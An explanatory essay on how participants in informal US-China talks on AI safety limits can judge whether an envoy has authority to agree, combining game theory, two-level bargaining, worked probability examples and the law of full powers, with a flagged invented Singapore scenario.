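# How negotiators in informal talks on AI safety limits can show that they have authority to agree

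## Informal talks on AI limits and the authority they need

Informal talks on AI limits are meetings, outside acknowledged official negotiations, about limiting how governments and companies build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists, former officials and think-tank staff attend them, sometimes with serving officials. Participants can agree on a text, but they often cannot prove that a government or company backs it, and sometimes they prefer not to prove it.

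In an invented case, eight people meet for two days in a hotel in Singapore. Four are American, including a retired general and a former diplomat, and four are Chinese, including a computer scientist and a researcher from an institute that reports to a ministry. By the second evening they have a one-page text under which neither country would let anyone train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation (10^27 arithmetic operations, say) until both have agreed on safety tests for models of that size. The diplomat then asks whether Beijing would honour such a cap. The researcher answers that the relevant departments are following the talks with interest. Asked the same about Washington, the diplomat mentions a friend on the National Security Council staff who has urged the group to keep going. Either answer could rest on a real instruction or only on politeness, so nobody in the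 room knows whether the other government would keep to the cap.

The doubt matters because whoever keeps a cap on training compute gives something up. A government that held back its own laboratories because of the Singapore text would have made that sacrifice for nothing if the other government had never heard of the text. But dismissing a genuine offer would have lost it the deal.

A principal is the government, company or leader on whose behalf someone negotiates. An envoy is anyone who speaks for a principal, or claims to, whether or not that person holds an official post. A mandate is the instructions and permissions the principal gives the envoy. Some mandates allow an envoy only to listen, carry messages or explore ideas. An envoy has authority to agree if the mandate lets them commit the principal to a deal. A mandate is unverifiable if the other side cannot check that it exists or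 what it allows. The retired general in Singapore may have no principal at all, which is harmful only if someone mistakes him for an envoy.

Negotiators can also represent companies. In mid-September 2026, some American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, an idea that was poorly received in China, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an American public-radio report. An envoy with full authority from one of those companies could still be unable to commit the US government to anything.

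### The tracks and the back channel

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and private experts. Track 2 talks involve only private individuals, usually in meetings run by think tanks or universities. The organisers of Track 2 talks hope to produce recommendations that both governments could accept.

An observer can learn from a meeting's track number who is attending, but very little about what they are authorized to do. An official can come to a Track 1.5 meeting with orders to promise nothing, and a professor at a Track 2 meeting can carry a message from a head of government. The professor is then part of a back channel, which is secret communication between leaderships, either direct or through intermediaries. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS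 that the U.S. side used Track 2 meetings to float ideas for restoring military talks that had broken off in 2022. Some of what participants heard in those meetings therefore came from a government, even though the format was private.

Governments often want an envoy's authority to be unclear. A leader who is curious about a cap on training compute, but whose own party would attack the idea, has reason to prefer an envoy who looks like a private citizen. This gives the leader deniability, the ability to say credibly that nobody authorised the contact. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in 2026, says that participants also speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. The drawback is that the other side cannot easily tell a cautious envoy from a well-connected amateur.

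### Four questions about an envoy

"Does this person have authority?" runs together four questions, and people readily take evidence on one of them as evidence on another.

Checking an envoy's identity means confirming their name, post and connection to the principal. A passport, a staff list or a telephone call to an embassy will usually be enough. The researcher in Singapore works at the institute, and the institute reports to a ministry, but those facts don't establish what instructions the researcher has, if any.

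It is much harder to find evidence of what the principal told the envoy they may do, since a mandate may consist of one private conversation. Mandates also vary in scope. "Find out whether the Americans would consider a cap" and "agree to a cap if the number is right" are both genuine mandates, and an envoy who holds the narrower one may be tempted to hint that they hold the wider one.

Ability to deliver means the principal's power to make its own side carry out what the envoy agreed. Even an honest, well-instructed envoy cannot supply this power if the principal lacks it. A president, for example, may sincerely favour a cap but have no law that binds the laboratories, or may preside over agencies that disagree with one another.

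Even a negotiator who has a real mandate at the meeting may lose it before anyone drafts a treaty, because leaders change their minds, lose elections and reshuffle their staffs.

Effort spent checking credentials can easily go to the question least in doubt. Suppose the Americans in Singapore put the chance that the researcher is genuine at 95 percent. If so, they see a 50 percent chance that Beijing has granted authority to agree; if that also holds, a 70 percent chance that Beijing can make its laboratories comply; and, given all of this, a 60 percent chance that the instruction survives until both governments act. The chance that all four conditions hold is about 20 percent. A flawless identity check raises it to 21 percent, while confirmation of the mandate raises it to 40 percent. These figures are made up, and a government may always adopt a text that it never authorised anyone to offer.

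### Official US-China talks on AI

Anyone judging an envoy's hints will compare them with the two governments' public record, which is short for the United States and China.

- November 2023, Woodside, California. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet about the risks of advanced AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva. The experts met. By the account of the White House under Biden, the American delegation came from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce, and the Chinese one from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. They exchanged views on safety and risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.
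- November 2024, Peru. Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials had explored the idea quietly beforehand. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, had alarmed both capitals.
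- 20 September 2026, New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade delegations, held trade talks at which the teams also discussed AI, as Xinhua reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- Late September 2026, Washington. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US side announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. The announcement came in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.
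- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met again beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met depends on which meetings count. The White House promised that the "next exchange" would take place by November 2026, which implies an earlier one. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York conversation as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dates the next session to 27 November and says it was being prepared through the same trade consultations. Three days before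 that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. News searches up to early December 2026 found no report of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promise as referring to the Shenzhen summit itself, in which case the two governments kept it.

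The G20, the group of large economies, will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) lists a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year alongside the summit. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Reuters expects tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be left to the Trump-Xi meeting.

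The official results so far are channels and principles, none of which limits AI development. The two governments have announced no cap on training compute, no conditional pause and no threshold that a laboratory may not cross. The understandings of November 2024 and November 2026 concern the use of AI in war and would leave a company free to train a model of any size. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

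The known plans for the dialogue do not include a cap either. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators and named three likely subjects: a common grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international setting for the discussion. The commentary, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, comes closest to a binding obligation on incident reports, calling for deadlines and for consequences when a side fails to report.

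An envoy who hinted in December 2026 that Washington would accept a cap would thus be going well beyond anything Washington has done in public. Quoting the president would not settle the matter, because two American envoys could each quote him accurately and give a Chinese listener opposite impressions of their mandate. At Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After meeting Xi on the same trip, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out sensible rules together, as UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports.

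Even in official (Track 1) talks, it can be unclear whether delegates have a mandate to agree. Everyone's identity was beyond question at Geneva, but the American account records only an exchange of perspectives, and nothing in it suggests that either delegation had authority to agree to a limit. The officials in charge have also changed. White House and State Department technology officials led for the United States in 2024, but in 2026 the lead passed to the Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, working through the trade talks. A scholar who spent 2024 getting to know the State Department's AI team would now have to ask whether those contacts still speak for any decision-maker.

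The change of administration shows how a mandate can lapse. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue and that they did not seem particularly interested. By May 2026, after Mythos, he saw a complete change within a few weeks. A Chinese participant who treated the American position of late 2024 as settled would have been wrong for more than a year, and after that would have been right only about American willingness to hold talks.

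It is also unclear what the principals themselves agreed in Shenzhen. Bessent spoke of a rule for military decisions, but VOA points out that no written statement released after the meeting contains it. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to the two countries keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The accounts are compatible, but the narrower and more demanding version rests on one side's oral report. The two sides' terms also differ. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman was still calling the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (吴 and 冯, 2026).

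### The unofficial talks alongside

Several sets of Track 2 talks run alongside the official ones. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that has worked on exchanges since 1972, holds several of them. Beran, its incoming president, said in September 2026 that another meeting was a couple of months away and that the committee planned to start from whatever the two presidents said jointly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs others, including a broad economic dialogue that covers AI. Sacks attended several sessions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer of 2026.

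The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue opened in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI as one of several subjects. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent representatives, and the American participants included the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). A dialogue between the two countries' political parties followed in Beijing on 12 November. It brought American party representatives, strategists and business people together with Chinese officials and academics, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI when he met the American participants, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. The party dialogue doesn't fit neatly into any track, because the Chinese Communist Party directs the state while a party in the United States does not speak for the government.

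One side of a nominally private meeting can be much closer to its government than the other. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to Track 2 talks than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says such talks need some government support on both sides to work. If Washington gives little support, an American participant's claim to know what the administration would accept deserves less weight, however distinguished the participant.

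Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could move first, because federal cooperation may come slowly, and build trust and a framework that might later spread. California is home to several of the leading laboratories and can pass laws that bind them, but it cannot commit the United States. A Chinese negotiator would have to decide whether a promise from California was worth having without a federal commitment.

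### Checking authority and checking compliance

Checking an envoy's authority means finding out, before or during the talks, whether a principal has given an instruction and what it covers. The evidence is inside the principal's own offices, in a cabinet decision, a leader's note or someone's memory of a conversation. Compliance checks take place once an agreement is in force and test whether each side is doing what it promised. For a cap on training compute, inspectors or instruments can look for evidence in chips, data centres and electricity use.

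At Shenzhen, two heads of state spoke face to face, so nobody had to ask whether an envoy had exceeded instructions. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. One question, raised by Centrum.cz, is whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. The Singapore meeting could easily have the opposite problem, because its computer scientists might draft an excellent annex on counting chips for a text that no government backs.

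Good monitoring makes authority less important, because a side that can detect a breach early risks less by trusting an envoy who lacks authority. But monitoring itself needs a principal's consent, since inspectors can enter a data centre only if someone with power over it lets them in. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. By the time of the first inspection, a government that misjudged the other side's mandate has already revealed how large a cap it would accept, and may have slowed its own laboratories.

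Monitoring also does not reveal why a limit was breached. Suppose a Chinese laboratory exceeds the Singapore cap a month after the meeting. Chip counts and power readings could show Washington that the training run took place, but not whether Beijing had cheated, had tried and failed to restrain the laboratory, had changed its mind, or had never agreed to the cap.

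## Why a claim of authority is hard to believe

The Americans in Singapore would learn little by asking the researcher whether he or she can commit Beijing. A researcher with authority to agree would probably say yes, but one without it might say the same, since that answer has no downside and keeps the Americans interested.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such messages can convey. In its model, a sender knows a number that the receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different actions, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. For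 example, an envoy who knew the lowest cap Beijing would accept would have reason to misstate the exact figure, and the Americans would allow for that. Both sides could rely on a rough answer at most, though it could be more precise if their interests were closer.

Authority is a harder case because almost every envoy who claims it wants to be believed. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that no equilibrium message is informative if the sender always prefers the same response. That leaves only a babbling equilibrium, which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one in which the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message.

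A claim of authority is a little more believable in real conversations, because some people dislike lying and others would face consequences for it later. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, note that if some senders never lie, a message has some value even when others do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and statements that cannot be false at the other. A scientist who expects to meet the same Americans every year for a decade has more to lose from a false claim than a businessman passing through Singapore, so the scientist's claim is somewhat more believable.

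Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of the job market explains what kind of signal would be more credible than words. Employers cannot see ability directly. But if able workers find studying easier, a long education can be worthwhile for them and not for others, and employers can then infer ability from a degree. The degree is informative because it is harder for less able workers to get. A flight to Singapore costs an impostor as much as it costs an authorised envoy, so making the trip is poor evidence of a mandate. Getting a ministry to postpone an announcement by a week would be easy for someone acting for the minister and very hard for anyone else, which is the idea behind tests of control.

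In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to foreign policy. He distinguished signals that cost a leader money at once, such as mobilising troops, from signals that carry a penalty only if the leader backs down, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Informal talks are badly suited to the second kind. A public promise binds a leader because the public heard it, and leaders often choose informal talks to keep what they say private.

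### Reasons to overstate authority, and to understate it

An envoy has a reason to exaggerate their authority, because seeming to have it brings better access. The other side sends more senior people, shares its drafts and may reveal how far it would go, which it has little reason to tell someone without authority. An envoy may also exaggerate to secure a deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that an agent's rewards can depend more on reaching a deal than on getting a good one. The organiser of a dialogue, who has to show funders a result, could easily be in that position.

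Principals can have their own reasons to let envoys exaggerate how much authority they have. An envoy can make insincere offers to learn what the other side would accept, and the principal risks little if the talks are deniable. A principal may also want to gain time. *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2018) suggests that North Korea might have entered back-channel talks in bad faith to gain time for its missile programme. A government that wanted time to finish a large training run could use an eager envoy in the same way.

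People can overstate their authority without lying, because they misjudge it. *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a manager at an American oil company who promised the owners of a truck stop a loan and a permanent discount on fuel if they built a motel next door. They built it and received the loan but not the discount, and the company argued that the manager had no authority to offer one. Under American contract law, a company can be bound by its agent's promise if the promise was incidental to the agent's authorised business and the other party reasonably believed that the agent had authority. That rule would be little help to the Americans in Singapore, who could hardly sue a government over a text that a researcher had approved.

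Envoys also have reason to claim less authority than they have, because limited authority can win them better terms. Schelling imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. If the buyer can choose freely, the seller can hold out for nearly that much. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw the same device in labour disputes, where union officials stir up their members before wage talks until the officials can no longer accept a low offer, and in American diplomacy, when Congress has fixed the government's position by law and will not reconvene in time to change it.

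A negotiator can use limited authority as a tactic even when no board or law imposes the limit. The negotiator settles the terms, announces that superiors must approve them, and comes back asking for more. To prevent this, the Program on Negotiation recommends in an article that negotiators establish the other person's authority before discussing substance. One reader objected that asking early invites posturing, because the other person names a limit, which may be false, and then finds it hard to abandon.

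Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested Schelling's idea in the laboratory by letting players commit to rejecting certain proposals before a bargaining game began. Responders, the players who receive the offers, exploited this option, but less than theory predicts. Schelling also stressed that such commitments are risky, because the talks fail if both sides make them or if one side commits to a position that the other cannot meet.

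An envoy in Singapore would ideally have full authority to accept the current text but no authority to make further concessions. The envoy therefore benefits from saying "I can agree to 10^27 tonight" and "I cannot go any lower", even if both are true. This gives the other side reason to doubt claims of limited authority as well as claims of broad authority.

### Instructions the other side cannot see

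Schelling's buyer gets the house for $16,000 only because the seller knows about the board's decision. Schelling stated that the other side must be able to see the instructions and see that nobody can change them. Economists later asked how much of this advantage remains when the instructions are secret.

Visible instructions can achieve a great deal. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which each player hires an agent under a contract that everyone can read. They proved that any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of such a game. (Subgame perfect equilibria exclude threats that a player would not carry out when the time came.)

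Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that the advantage of using an agent can vanish when the contracts are hidden. The result requires it to be common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to work for a principal, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, are then the same whether or not the principal uses an agent. An opponent who cannot read the instructions cannot react to them, so the principal does best to order whatever it would have done in person, and the opponent expects this. Katz added that the conditions typically fail in practice. A contract written only to motivate an agent, or to share risk with one, may then commit the agent as a side effect.

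Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another way hidden instructions can still matter. In their example, a proposer must choose between a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing in person accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

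Now suppose the responder can hire an agent. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, while a soft contract pays for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract and sees that it is tough, he makes the high offer. If he knows only that there is an agent, the low offer earns him $5 from a soft agent and nothing from a tough one, while the high offer earns him $1 from either. The low offer therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of a soft contract is above one in five.

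There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer would assume that any agent is probably soft, so the responder does not hire one. In the other, the responder hires an agent who is tough with a probability of at least four in five, and the proposer makes the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more reasonable. Agents cost money, and no responder would pay one merely to accept what the responder would have accepted anyway, so the proposer can infer something about the contract from the decision to hire.

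Koçkesen and Ok's argument assumes that the opponent sees that the principal has sent an agent, that the agent is not too expensive, and that nobody rewrites the contract once play begins. The first and third assumptions often fail in informal talks. The Americans in Singapore do not know whether Beijing sent the researcher, and if it did, an official could telephone overnight with new instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also let only one side use an agent, whereas both sides in Singapore might. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, a later paper, extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign contracts.

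Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) identifies further situations in which a principal gains from an agent whose instructions are hidden. The gain depends on whether the principal gives the agent orders or only incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. A hidden mandate therefore loses much of its value as a commitment, but not necessarily all. Regular meetings, or a fair chance that the instructions will leak, could restore some of that value. All these theorems concern abstract games, and most treat the mandate as a pay contract, which only roughly resembles a diplomat's orders.

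In experiments, hidden delegation has hurt the side that used it. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. When responders used agents under terms the proposer could not see, the responders' share fell because proposers expected the agents to accept lower offers. The proposers' behaviour was closer to the pessimistic equilibrium than to the one Koçkesen and Ok favour.

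Sutan and Vranceanu tested false claims about who had made a decision. Proposers, who were students at a business school in Dijon, could let a third player choose the offer, or choose it themselves and pretend that the third player had. In the version where the third player could not refuse to take part, proposers claimed 170 times to have delegated, and 116 of those claims were false. Responders could not check the claims, and they accepted 72 percent of the low offers that came with them, whether the claim was true or false.

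When the third player could refuse to play the scapegoat, 19 percent of those asked did. But more proposers tried to lie, 53 percent instead of 43, and about as many false claims reached the responders as before. The students were playing for around ten euros and nobody punished liars, so we can't infer much about how often diplomats lie. Responders treated true and false claims alike because they couldn't tell them apart, and this is more likely to be true of diplomats too.

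### Two-level games

The authority to commit a government can be divided among many people. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and each negotiator's own side then decides at Level II whether to ratify it. Ratification here means any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can take effect. A legislature may have to vote, but ministries, armed forces, trade unions or public opinion can also be decisive. The problem is not limited to democracies, since the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. For a cap on training compute, the Level II players might include security agencies and the AI laboratories.

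A side's win-set is the set of all agreements it would ratify. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. Suppose Washington could ratify any cap of 10^27 operations or more, and Beijing any cap up to 3 × 10^27. The negotiators can bargain over any cap between those figures. If Congress then makes clear that it will reject anything below 2 × 10^27, the American negotiators are likely to get a higher cap. But if Congress insists on at least 4 × 10^27, no deal is possible because Beijing could not ratify a cap that high.

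A small win-set thus helps a negotiator the way Schelling's board helped the buyer. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes a negotiator's promise more likely to fail at home.

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement ratified. Prime Minister Sato of Japan, for example, proved unable to keep a promise he made to President Nixon about textiles. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted American promises to cut the budget deficit because they feared that the Reagan administration could not carry them out, however sincere the president was. An outsider may struggle to tell the two kinds apart,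 and a government that has cheated has an obvious reason to blame its parliament.

Negotiators can take account of the limits on what a leader can deliver at home. President Carter's ability to deliver on energy policy was a major issue throughout the 1978 Bonn economic summit. The Americans worked to convince the others that domestic politics limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise. Carter said afterwards that each leader had "been careful not to promise more than he can deliver". The participants carried out virtually all of the agreement.

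Bonn also shows that a genuine envoy can mislead. Putnam found that each of the main governments was divided, with a minority in each wanting the policy that foreigners were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. An envoy in Singapore might speak for one ministry that wants a cap and hopes a text agreed with the Americans will help it win the argument in Beijing. The envoy's statement that "my government is interested" would then be true of only part of the government. High rank only partly guards against this problem. Mukharji and Zeckhauser recount that when Secretary of State Rex Tillerson announced in September 2017 that the United States had direct channels to North Korea, Trump immediately denounced the effort in public.

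Outsiders tend to judge the other side's domestic politics badly. *Level II Negotiations* (Sebenius, 2012) cites a study of international crises which found that decision-makers only occasionally tried to assess the other side's domestic politics, and did it poorly. What envoys tell their own public can also narrow the range of deals that the other side could get accepted at home. After a session on the Geneva Accord, an unofficial plan for peace between Israelis and Palestinians, an Israeli participant trying to show progress at home suggested that the Palestinians had given up the right of return. Palestinians reacted angrily, denials followed almost at once, and the episode hurt the plan's chances of wider support.

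### How much evidence is enough

An example with illustrative figures shows that a claim of authority adds little evidence, while a good test can add a lot. Before the researcher says anything about authority, the Americans think there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing has granted it. They also think that 95 percent of envoys with authority would claim to have it, as would 85 percent of those without it.

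Out of 1,000 such envoys, 300 would have authority, and 285 of them would claim it. Of the 700 without authority, 595 would also claim it. Only 285 of the 880 claimants would be telling the truth, so hearing the claim raises the Americans' belief that an envoy has authority from 0.30 to only about 0.32. Not claiming authority would change their belief more, lowering it to about 0.13, because only 15 of the 120 envoys who don't claim authority have it.

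If the same 1,000 envoys took a test that 90 percent of those with authority and 10 percent of the others pass, 270 of the 300 with authority would pass, and 70 of the 700 without it. The probability that an envoy who passed has authority would be about 0.79. After a second, independent test of the same quality, 243 authorised envoys and 7 others would have passed both, and the probability would be about 0.97.

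How sure a negotiator must be that an envoy has authority depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a genuine offer gains 1, acting on a false one loses 4, and walking away gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the envoy has authority, acting gains *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than walking away only if *p* is above 0.80.

| Evidence | Chance of authority | Average result of acting |
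|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −2.50 |
| Claim only | 0.32 | −2.38 |
| One test passed | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Two tests passed, partly dependent | 0.87 | +0.35 |
| Two tests passed, independent | 0.97 | +0.86 |

Passing the test once leaves the Americans' belief just below the threshold for acting. If they also counted the researcher's claim, and treated it as independent of the test, their belief would reach 0.81 and they should act. But a starting estimate of 0.28 instead of 0.30 would leave it below the threshold, and nobody in Singapore can know the starting figure that precisely. It is easier to change the threshold. If the first step were modest enough that accepting a false offer did no more harm than accepting a genuine one did good, the threshold would fall to 0.50 and one pass would be more than enough.

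Two tests are often less than twice as good as one, which is why the table includes the fourth row. Suppose that half the time the second result repeats the first, and the rest of the time the tests are independent. An unauthorised envoy who has passed the first test then has a 55 percent chance of passing the second, instead of 10 percent, and two passes raise belief only to 0.87. If every later result repeated the first, belief would stay at 0.79 however many times the Americans ran the test.

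Two tests of a negotiator's authority can easily rely on the same contact without anyone noticing. If the Americans ask for a change in a ministry's published schedule and then for an unpublished document from the same ministry, an unauthorised researcher with one helpful friend there could arrange both. The second test is stronger evidence if that friend could not help with it, for instance because it needs the consent of a different part of the government.

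## The case for formal credentials

Long before economists modelled unknown envoys, diplomats expected an envoy to bring a document from the ruler, and they read it before discussing anything else. On this view, the Americans in Singapore should have asked the researcher for a paper on the first morning, before anyone wrote about training compute. It would have shown who had sent the researcher and what he or she had permission to do. If the researcher had no such paper, the eight could still have talked, but nobody would have mistaken their text for an offer.

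A written credential is better evidence of authority than a spoken claim because an unauthorised person cannot easily get one. Forgery is possible, but one call to the foreign ministry would expose it. The credential also sets out the limits of the mandate, so an envoy who may only explore a cap cannot hint that they may accept one. And once a government has issued the right document, international law makes it hard for that government to disown what its envoy signs.

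### What full powers say

Diplomats show their authority with a document called full powers, in which a state names a person to conclude a treaty for it. Despite the name, the document is usually narrow and covers one person, one text and one act.

A head of state, head of government or foreign minister has to sign the instrument of full powers. In the United States, the president did so until October 1968, when he delegated the task to the secretary of state, according to the State Department memorandum *Full Powers* (Taft, 1989). In the United Nations' *Model Instrument of Full Powers*, the minister authorises a named person to sign a named treaty on behalf of the government, and adds the place and date. The minister also chooses between "subject to ratification", which means that the signature alone will not bind the state, and "without reservation as to ratification".

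For treaties deposited with the UN secretary-general, the UN's Treaty Section checks full powers before the signing. The United Nations' *Full Powers Guidelines* (2010) list what it looks for: the treaty's title, an express permission to sign, the signatory's full name and title, the date and place, and the signature of the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A seal is optional and cannot replace the signature. The section accepts emailed scans. A state can also deposit general full powers for one person, who then needs no new document for each treaty.

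According to the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025), the representatives of two countries signing a treaty show each other their full powers at the signing or exchange them. If they keep the originals, they give each other copies.

Full powers do not reveal all of an envoy's instructions. Under the same guidelines, American negotiators who hold full powers always need a separate written instruction before they sign. Taft adds that full powers must never mention such domestic conditions. An American envoy could therefore show the Chinese side valid full powers while under orders not to sign until Washington sends that instruction.

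Timing also makes it hard to settle authority before substance. Full powers can cover negotiation as well as signature, but they usually name a particular treaty, and none exists at the start of informal talks. On the first morning, the researcher could at most have brought a letter stating a subject and what they were permitted to do, such as "to discuss limits on training compute".

### Who needs them

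The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out who can represent a state in concluding a treaty. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law. Under Article 7, a person represents a state if they produce the appropriate document, known as full powers, or if the states' practice or other circumstances show that they meant to do without one. Some office-holders need no document. The article distinguishes between adopting a text, which only settles its wording, and consenting to be bound by it.

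| Person | Can adopt a text without full powers | Can bind the state without full powers |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state, head of government, foreign minister | Yes | Yes |
| Ambassador | Yes, for a treaty with the host country | No |
| Delegate accredited to a conference or international organisation | Yes, in that conference or organisation | No |
| Any other minister or official | No | No |
| Private citizen | No | No |

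The last two rows apply only if the states have not agreed to dispense with full powers. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier led the AI talks in New York in September 2026, and both belong in the fourth row. Either would ordinarily need full powers to sign a binding cap, although nobody doubts that they speak for their governments.

The convention grew out of the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published with a commentary on each rule. The commentary calls full powers the "fundamental safeguard" by which representatives establish each other's qualifications. It also records that states had once asked for full powers almost every time, but by the 1960s concluded many treaties in simplified form, such as an exchange of notes, usually without them.

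Full powers also used to guarantee more than they do now. Before the nineteenth century, ratification was a formality in which a sovereign confirmed that the envoy had really held the powers he showed. If they were in order, the sovereign had to ratify. Governments later began to use ratification to submit treaties to parliament, and it became a fresh decision on the treaty itself. An envoy's papers now establish who may sign, but not whether a legislature will approve. The United States ratifies a treaty only with the Senate's consent, so a Chinese negotiator who had seen valid American full powers would still have to wait for 67 senators to vote for the treaty.

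The convention applies only to sovereign states. Other law governs an AI company's promises, and who can bind the company is a separate question. The US Constitution bars California, like every other US state, from making treaties and requires it to get the consent of Congress for any lesser agreement with a foreign power.

### Acts without authority

Under Article 8, a signature given without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission thought such cases rare but found several. In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions without authority. He had no powers for one, and had obtained powers for the other by letting Washington believe he would sign a quite different treaty. In 1951 a delegate at Stresa, in Italy, signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority only from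 Norway. Both episodes ended harmlessly because the treaties needed ratification and the governments ratified them.

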